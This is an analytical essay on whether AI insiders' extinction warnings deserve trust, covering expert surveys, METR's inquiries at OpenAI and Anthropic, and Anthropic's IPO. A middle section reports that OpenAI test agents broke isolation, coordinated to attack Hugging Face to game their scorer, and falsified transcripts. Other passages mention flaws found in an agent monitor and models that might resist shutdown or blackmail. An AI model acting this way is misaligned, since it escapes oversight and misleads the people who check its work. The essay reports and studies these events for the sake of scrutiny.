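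The Clock's hand stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when nuclear war was probably closer than at any other time. The crisis ended before a monthly magazine could react, and Rabinowitch said in any case that he wanted the Clock to follow lasting changes in the danger. That is a reasonable choice, but few people who see the Clock on the news would guess that it works this way.

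The people who set the Clock also want to alarm the public. Rabinowitch spoke of scaring people into rationality, and PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) calls the *Bulletin* a "science-oriented advocacy group". Kennette Benedict, who became the *Bulletin*'s executive director in 2005, told its editor in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025) that communications staff at the foundation where she had worked "drooled over" the Clock as a way to reach people. She had the Clock redesigned and added climate change to the threats it reflects in 2007, although some of her board and the *Chicago Tribune* thought this addition would dilute the message.

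Listeners who know all this should pay more attention to the direction the hand moves than to the number of minutes. When the *Bulletin* moved it back to 17 minutes in 1991, it showed that its experts would say when they thought things had improved, which someone who only ever sounds the alarm cannot show. But they last moved the hand away from midnight in 2010, and every change since has brought it closer. Listeners cannot tell from the Clock alone whether the world has become steadily more dangerous or the *Bulletin* has become readier to warn.

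The Doomsday Clock's 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight is the closest ever, but it covers several dangers at once, whereas the 1953 setting of two minutes concerned nuclear weapons. The 2026 setting therefore does not mean that nuclear war is more likely than it was in 1953.

Readers who want numbers get more from the *Bulletin* when it publishes evidence. Since 1987 its *Nuclear Notebook* has estimated the size of each country's nuclear arsenal, largely from public sources. Governments keep most of these figures secret, so the estimates may be wrong, but other researchers can see how they were made and correct them.

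### The Bulletin and AI

Rabinowitch expected the atomic bomb to be only the first of many "dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science". Mecklin, who joined the *Bulletin* in 2011 and became editor in chief in 2014, had followed AI since about 2006 and brought it into the magazine's coverage. The *Bulletin* is now running a year-long AI project that includes investigative reporting. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, helps to fund the project.

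Since a reorganisation in 2008, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board has set the Clock. Its chair is Daniel Holz, a physics professor at the University of Chicago, according to CBS News' *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight*. It consults a Board of Sponsors, which the Bulletin says includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the Science and Security Board called for international guidelines on the use of AI, partly because language models were increasingly being used in critical processes despite doubts about their accuracy (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Disruptive technologies*, 2026).

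Much of the *Bulletin*'s recent writing on AI concerns its effect on nuclear weapons. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 and warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control.

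On this subject the *Bulletin* can draw on eighty years of work on how nuclear crises happen. But while its founders had built the bomb they spoke about, Holz and Mecklin did not build today's AI. They have to rely largely on what the AI companies publish and what insiders will tell them to judge whether the companies can control their next models.

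## What people inside AI companies know, and how outsiders can check it

An AI company's employees may know better than the *Bulletin*'s editors what its unreleased models can do, how well its safeguards work, and what their colleagues privately believe. They can't know in the same way whether a future system would escape human control, because nobody has observed such a system.

Public warnings tend to mix claims about what current models do with predictions about future ones. When Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher backed Coxon in September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called it "reckless" not to take such people seriously, since they see models that the public does not. It also called their warnings impossible to validate. Both remarks are fair, but they apply to different claims. Someone with the right access could check an employee's report of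 what a model did last week, but no amount of access would let anyone check today what a far more capable model will do in ten years.

### What inside access adds

Access helps most with unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by early November 2026 Anthropic had trained three models that the public could not use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could support the view that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace, but he thinks the internal models' scores rule that out. An outsider could therefore have reasoned well from everything Anthropic had released and still been wrong about how fast its models were improving.

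Insiders also know more about safeguards, but access is only useful if someone looks for faults. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it was up to and including 21 July 2026, according to a summary that accompanies Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

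Insiders are almost the only people who can report what their colleagues believe. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This supports Coxon's claim that the fear inside the company is sincere. Senior employees' concern is evidence of danger only to the extent that they know something relevant that other people don't.

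Working inside an AI company helps only indirectly in judging whether a future system would escape control. An insider may know how current models behave when they find a gap in their restrictions, and how soon more capable ones will arrive. Predicting human extinction from that knowledge also requires assumptions about how future systems will behave and whether people would have time to correct a failure.

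The experts seem to disagree more about these assumptions than about the facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments in Lex Fridman podcast interviews into their premises. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Koçak and her colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and judged that 82% contradicted each other. The two sides differed mostly over forecasts and over what would cause what, and rarely over current facts.

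If the same is true of the wider debate, a sceptic who spent a month inside Anthropic might become better informed but keep the same opinion. But podcast guests argue mainly from public facts, so we can't learn from the study how much private facts would change their minds.

### The certainty trough

People who work directly on a technology can be less sure of it than people one step removed. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers made nuclear missiles precise. The specialists who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement had gone into them, and had some doubts. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures were more confident. Uncertainty rose again among people who were hostile to the programme or preferred another weapon, such as the bomber. MacKenzie called this pattern a "certainty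 trough" because the confident users sit in a dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

For AI, this predicts that the researchers who train and test models will have doubts about the safeguards, while managers, customers and investors who rely on their results will be more confident. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence fits the prediction. Anthropic's official risk report of February 2026 may fit it too. In it, the company argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with some non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

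However, MacKenzie was writing about confidence in a technology, which is not the opposite of fear. A researcher who doubts that a safeguard works may also doubt predictions of doom. Marks's remark also fits the theory poorly, because senior staff are usually further from the daily tests than junior researchers and so should be more confident. Senior staff may be more worried because they see more of the company, or because they joined earlier, when Anthropic was small and attracted people who already feared AI.

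The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged MacKenzie's certainty trough in 2005, after studying climate modellers. The idea assumes that the producers of a technology are the best judges of its accuracy. Lahsen found that modellers could become attached to their simulations, and that other atmospheric scientists were sometimes more alert to the flaws. A climate model is also too large for one person to master, so each modeller produces some parts and uses the rest. She concluded that distance from the work was too simple a measure.

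Her account suggests that AI researchers may overrate what their models can do, and some evidence supports this. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that users' median estimate of the gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, and it saw tentative reasons to doubt even that.

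MacKenzie's theory is a reason to take builders' doubts about a safeguard seriously, while Lahsen's is a reason to check their claims when they are impressed by their own model. Lahsen's theory also matters for forecasts of catastrophe, which depend on biology, computer security, politics and AI. A specialist in one of these fields who has never worked for an AI company may notice a weak step in the argument that the company's researchers miss.

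### Insiders' and outsiders' estimates

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is hard to compare with outsiders' figures because hardly anyone else has answered the same question. The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 it surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those invited. Their median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

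AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%. The second question covers only some of the first question's routes to disaster, so its answer should be no higher. People seem to give figures like these without much calculation, and a difference of a few percentage points between two groups may come from the wording.

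This survey also includes insiders, since company researchers publish at the same conferences as academics. In September 2026, AI Impacts published a newer survey of 1,580 researchers, who had answered it in December 2024. Neither survey can reflect what people learned from the models of 2025 and 2026.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, they estimated a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm to something intangible, such as democracy, on the scale of a civilisation.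 Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so although the panel's figure is higher than Hubinger's, it doesn't show that its members were more afraid of extinction.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
| AI Impacts respondents, October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | No deadline | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
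| Forecasters in an earlier tournament, whom Saeri and colleagues cite | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, including large financial losses | Five years | Mean 21.5% |

The Delphi study doesn't show whether insiders are more worried either, because its averages cover the whole panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may hold positions in organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it had no influence on the results.

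Hubinger's figure is higher than the most comparable outside estimates and covers a shorter period. That could be because he knows more, but he also gave it later than the others, after a year of rapid progress. He also volunteered it to support a colleague's warning, and an Anthropic researcher who put the risk at 1% would have had less reason to post that evening.

One of the best-known sceptics, Yann LeCun, was an insider. He helped to develop the methods behind today's AI and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he argued on Fridman's podcast in 2024 that the catastrophic risks were overstated. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his case, people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and these assistants will block attacks much as a spam filter blocks junk email. In their account, he also argues that countermeasures have followed past breakthroughs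 and that new advances will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun's argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun relies on countermeasures, which will work only if early failures leave people able to develop them.

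LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that takes a different approach to AI. That puts him on the far side of MacKenzie's trough, among people committed to a rival technology. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, is in the same group. Many of Marcus's doubts are about how reliable current systems are, which outsiders can test on released models.

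### Selection and shared opinions

Even if a perfect survey found that safety researchers at AI companies were more worried than anyone else, they might not have learned to worry there. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried ones join safety teams (60 people) and only 5% of the others do (40), then 60% of the safety researchers will be very worried, compared with 20% of the field. This would happen even if nobody on those teams ever saw anything alarming. (These figures are invented.)

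Selection can also work the other way. Some of the people who fear AI most refuse to work for the companies that build it, and others resign, as Coxon did. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype is unlikely to spend a career studying how it might kill people. A change of mind is better evidence than a level of worry, because selection is less likely to explain it. If researchers who joined an AI company unworried became worried after seeing its models, that would be stronger evidence about the models than Marks's comparison of junior and senior staff.

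Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are no more independent of one another than the signatories of the 2023 statement were. They worked at the same company, and Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon. Their agreement makes it less likely that Coxon misreported the mood at Anthropic, but it is much weaker evidence that the mood is justified, since they may share a mistake. The Delphi panel has a milder form of this problem because its members read one another's reasons before giving their final answers.

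### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Outsiders don't have to rely on opinions if a company lets some of them see the evidence. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, a large group of the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

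OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but joined in anyway. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts of their own work, always on a small scale.

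If an employee had claimed this without records, many people would have dismissed it as science fiction. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had studied AI risk for years, but she wrote afterwards in Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate in large numbers to get around restrictions, which matters to anyone who hopes to keep a more capable system isolated, though it does not show that agents would try to kill anyone.

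A company that chooses which records outsiders see can affect their conclusions without intending to mislead anyone. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simpler search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors, and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They revised their report substantially after each new round of access.

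OpenAI also agreed the investigation's scope in advance. It covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were. It also excluded a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Before the investigation, METR had said that a full inquiry should look for root causes and might take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

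The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. Both the message records and the transcripts support the broad findings, which therefore deserve more confidence than the individual accounts of what an agent was thinking.

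### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's second investigation took much longer, and outsiders can check much less of it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the development of AI. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| | OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's rate of progress |
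|---|---|---|
| Time inside the company | Six days | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, the message records, talks with nine researchers | Test scores of unreleased models, data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, about 15 interviews |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
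| What the company could remove | Anything not public | Anything not public |
| What METR said about removals | Nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise | Most of the evidence it found most informative |

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main evidence it could publish was an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

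The result depends on analytical choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant.

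This broadly confirms what insiders had been saying in public, and it shows that some outsiders had expected too little acceleration. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. Some well-informed outsiders should therefore have given more weight to what insiders said about the pace of development.

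The assessment also corrected Anthropic, which had said publicly in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible but made the company sound surer than it was.

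METR said Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's employees were warning the public about AI at about the time the company's report made progress look slower than METR thought it was.

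The public cannot check the central estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld information from METR. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division, so the decision does not show what the check would have found.

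Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious because publishing details that speed up progress could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But both reasons support the same removals, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence each one covers.

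### How far to trust the evaluators

Readers of the Anthropic assessment have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. But it needs their permission to return. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of its judgement calls. METR also admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

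These are secondary interests in Thompson's sense, and most of them would incline METR to be lenient, so its criticisms of a company deserve somewhat more weight than its reassurances. METR risked future access when it wrote that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, but it risked nothing with Anthropic by agreeing that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. However, METR's staff are also among the people who worry about AI. Cotra called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot", and a reader may suspect a knowledge bias towards alarm. METR's team had expected less acceleration than it found, which is some evidence against such a bias.

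In September 2026 Anthropic promised to go further and embed outside evaluators in the company. They would have some of an employee's access but not the salary or shares. None of the atomic scientists had that combination. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this commitment but showed why such evaluators were a good idea. Embedded evaluators could follow a model as it developed, whereas METR's review of the July models appeared in November. They would also have more time to notice that records were missing.

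More time inside the company would not by itself give evaluators the right to publish their findings or to finish a check the company wanted to drop. Letting them publish everything would raise McCandlish's objection about helping competitors. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says lawmakers should want to see METR's full report. If Congress obtained the report and kept it confidential, people who do not depend on Anthropic for access could check METR's estimate without giving rival companies the details.

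## Whether AI leaders' warnings serve their own companies

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Nasdaq stock exchange that there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI would go with little attention to safety and how it would go with an obsession with safety. By the close of trading he was worth more than $20 billion. Critics of the AI companies have long suspected that warnings like his help sell the product, distract from its faults, or keep smaller rivals out of the market.

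### What the founders and employees own

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* The shares went on sale at $83 and closed 17% higher. Reports of the company's value that day differ because there are two ways to count its shares. Hindustan Times gives about $1.3 trillion, which counts only existing shares, or about $1.8 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which adds the shares Anthropic would have to issue if everyone with a right to new shares, such as an employee with stock options, used it.

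Each of the seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. NPR reports that the company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, so even those who sold the maximum still had 90% of their holdings tied to the future share price.

The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. A founder with $20 billion would keep $4 billion, so the pledge greatly reduces what he could gain personally by misjudging a danger. A conflict of interest remains, because $4 billion is still a fortune and people who plan to give money away usually want more to give.

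Anthropic has a safeguard against this pressure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust.

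By Thompson's standard these conflicts of interest are very severe, but a listener cannot tell from them whether the money encourages leaders to overstate the danger or understate it. Anyone who says the warnings are self-serving has to explain how the warnings benefit the companies financially.

### Three ways that alarm could pay

One explanation is that AI leaders' warnings advertise their products. In the week after the 2023 extinction statement, critics said that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023). The argument has three premises. People who hear that AI might end the world must conclude that it is worth buying. The resulting sales and investment must exceed what the companies lose when the warnings frighten other people. And the leaders must be warning partly for that reason,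 so that they would warn less if it were not profitable. If this is right, the leaders should sound most alarmed in front of customers and investors.

Emily Bender made a different charge, that talk of extinction is a distraction. She tweeted that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to divert people from data theft, wasteful energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. Her argument holds only if people have a limited capacity to worry about AI, so that fear of extinction leaves less concern for present harms, and if the companies know this and benefit from it.

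*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, on whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments did not test the effect of years of coverage or measure how legislators and editors divide their time. They are still the most direct evidence on Bender's claim, and they count against it.

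The record in Congress is more mixed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft bill on catastrophic risk that also covered AI-assisted fraud and the effect of AI on jobs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). So lawmakers can deal with both kinds of harm at once. But under Anthropic's own draft bill, the power to block models would not cover fraud, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Bender could fairly say that a law written around catastrophe may do little about the harms she listed, even if the public cares about them as much as before.

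The third charge is regulatory capture. On this view, large AI companies exaggerate the danger so that frightened legislators will pass strict rules. Compliance would cost a large company little relative to its revenue but would ruin a start-up. President Trump's draft executive order of 19 November 2025, published in Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*, blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Longterm Wiki summarises a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* which argues that AI safety rules are particularly open to regulatory capture.

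The charge of capture is the easiest of the three to check, because companies take positions on bills. If the charge is right, we would expect companies to support rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow and oppose rules that would constrain their own work.

### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus that companies must file to list their shares in the United States. In it, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also said models might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to stay in operation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company also listed its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as risks.

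Companies are required to disclose what could go wrong, as Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains. Under American securities law, investors who lose money can sue over an important risk that the prospectus left out. If Anthropic names a danger that later comes about, shareholders will find it harder to claim that the company misled them, though the disclosure doesn't protect it from other people whom a model might injure. Shareholders couldn't sue after human extinction, but the passages that warn of it also cover smaller disasters. A careful lawyer would have wanted these warnings included whether or not Anthropic's leaders worried about AI, so the warnings are very weak evidence of what those leaders believe.

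The length of the warnings doesn't show much either. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people expect quantum computers to wipe out humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

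In September Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and he has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. But after a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

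If thezvi is right, this is a problem for the idea that alarm is advertising. An advertisement for dangerous power should have impressed the readers of the prospectus, who were about to invest $81 billion. Legal caution also favoured saying more about the danger, because the penalties for false statements in a prospectus also apply to a company that understates a serious risk. Those penalties therefore give only weak support to a critic who argues that the prospectus shows what the leaders really think and that Amodei exaggerates in public. More likely, Anthropic expected talk of catastrophe to put investors off. One small investor told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted, that people were asking why they should invest in a technology "that's making my life worse".

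A narrower version of the charge, that alarm about AI helps Anthropic against its competitors, is more plausible. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of the risks and suggested that it was best placed to handle them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amodei has written that the company tried to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". A reputation for being careful is more valuable when people think the technology is dangerous, and it helps with hiring. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told NPR that many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its focus on safety. Anthropic may well have a commercial reason to publicise the danger, then, but a company can also benefit in this way from a warning that is true.

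The prospectus also contains a statement that fits badly with Amodei's warnings. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. In September, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

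### Scott Alexander's reply

In an October 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander called all three charges "clearly false". He argued that AI experts with no ties to the companies are just as concerned, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the experts, Alexander relies mainly on AI Impacts' survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He says most of them were academics without company ties. The survey therefore shows that worry is common in a group where most people have no AI shares to protect. But Alexander does not separate the academics' answers from those of company researchers, so the survey can't show that the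 two groups worry equally.

He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for a decade before leaving in 2023. Hinton's warnings may deserve more attention because he gave up his position, but he isn't an example of someone who formed his views outside the industry. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is a better example. Several of Alexander's other examples are also former insiders, including Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked at OpenAI.

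Even with these corrections, Alexander has shown only that the companies did not invent the fear of AI, not that they don't exploit it. A manufacturer of burglar alarms may exploit a real rise in burglary, and we could not tell from police statistics whether his advertisements were disinterested. Outside experts make the company leaders' motives less important, because a listener who trusts the experts doesn't need to rely on the leaders at all.

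The second part of Alexander's reply is the strongest. Amodei took part in a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he wanted the organisations building AI to cooperate because he feared an arms race in which they neglected safety. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and win.

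Elon Musk, who now leads xAI, called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI company. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Neither man could have been protecting an AI company's share price, which makes it much more likely that their general fear of AI is sincere.

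Someone with a sincere, long-held belief can still make proposals based on it that suit their own interests. In the same post Altman wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He presumably counted the company he was about to start among the good guys. Later that year he joked that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime there will be great companies". He evidently saw no contradiction between fearing the technology and expecting people to profit from it.

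If Amodei has feared an AI arms race since at least 2017, that fear alone does not explain why he called on the whole industry to slow down in September 2026, about six weeks before he filed the prospectus. He may have been responding to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which would be a good reason. But an industry-wide slowdown would also suit Anthropic, because rivals would have less chance to overtake it if it was ahead, and Anthropic would have time to recover if it was behind, as thezvi thinks it was for part of the summer. Since a critic could find a selfish motive in either case, the timing is weak evidence both for and against the charge of self-interest.

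Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber and an unfriendly observer of Anthropic, has moved some way towards Alexander's view. He said he had never seen a company lead its field and also be its most negative commentator. At first he thought Anthropic wanted good publicity and regulatory capture. After meeting more people there, he decided that they really believe they are creating something superior to humans, according to NDTV's *"Anthropic Thinks It's Creating A God" Say Veteran Investors*. Gurley plainly dislikes what he found, so his conclusion that they are sincere is more persuasive than an admirer's would be. But he was talking about their belief in AI's power, and he described some of them as excited rather than afraid.

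Alexander's last argument is that using alarm to promote a company would be bad business. Some evidence supports this. Mother Jones reports that lawmakers of both parties have proposed heavy taxes on AI companies, a pause in developing the most advanced models and a cabinet department to oversee them. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. On the day of the listing, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and near the Nasdaq. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders told the public their products might replace people or worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed them.

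On the other hand, Anthropic, the company that warns most loudly, has just completed the largest share offering in history, two years after investors valued it at around $20 billion. Its warnings have not ruined it, though the offering doesn't show that they helped either, because nobody can say what the company would be worth if Amodei had kept quiet. The argument also assumes that executives can tell in advance what will be good for business. When Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023, he may have expected lawmakers to be much friendlier than they are now, so his request may have been meant to help his company even if it turned out badly.

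### Public calls for regulation and positions on bills

Most of Anthropic's record does not fit the claim that AI company leaders want regulation in order to crush small competitors. If they did, the bills they support should bear heavily on small companies. In a June 2025 essay in The New York Times, Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which would have spared his own company from state regulation. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he asked for federal transparency rules instead. Later that year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties.

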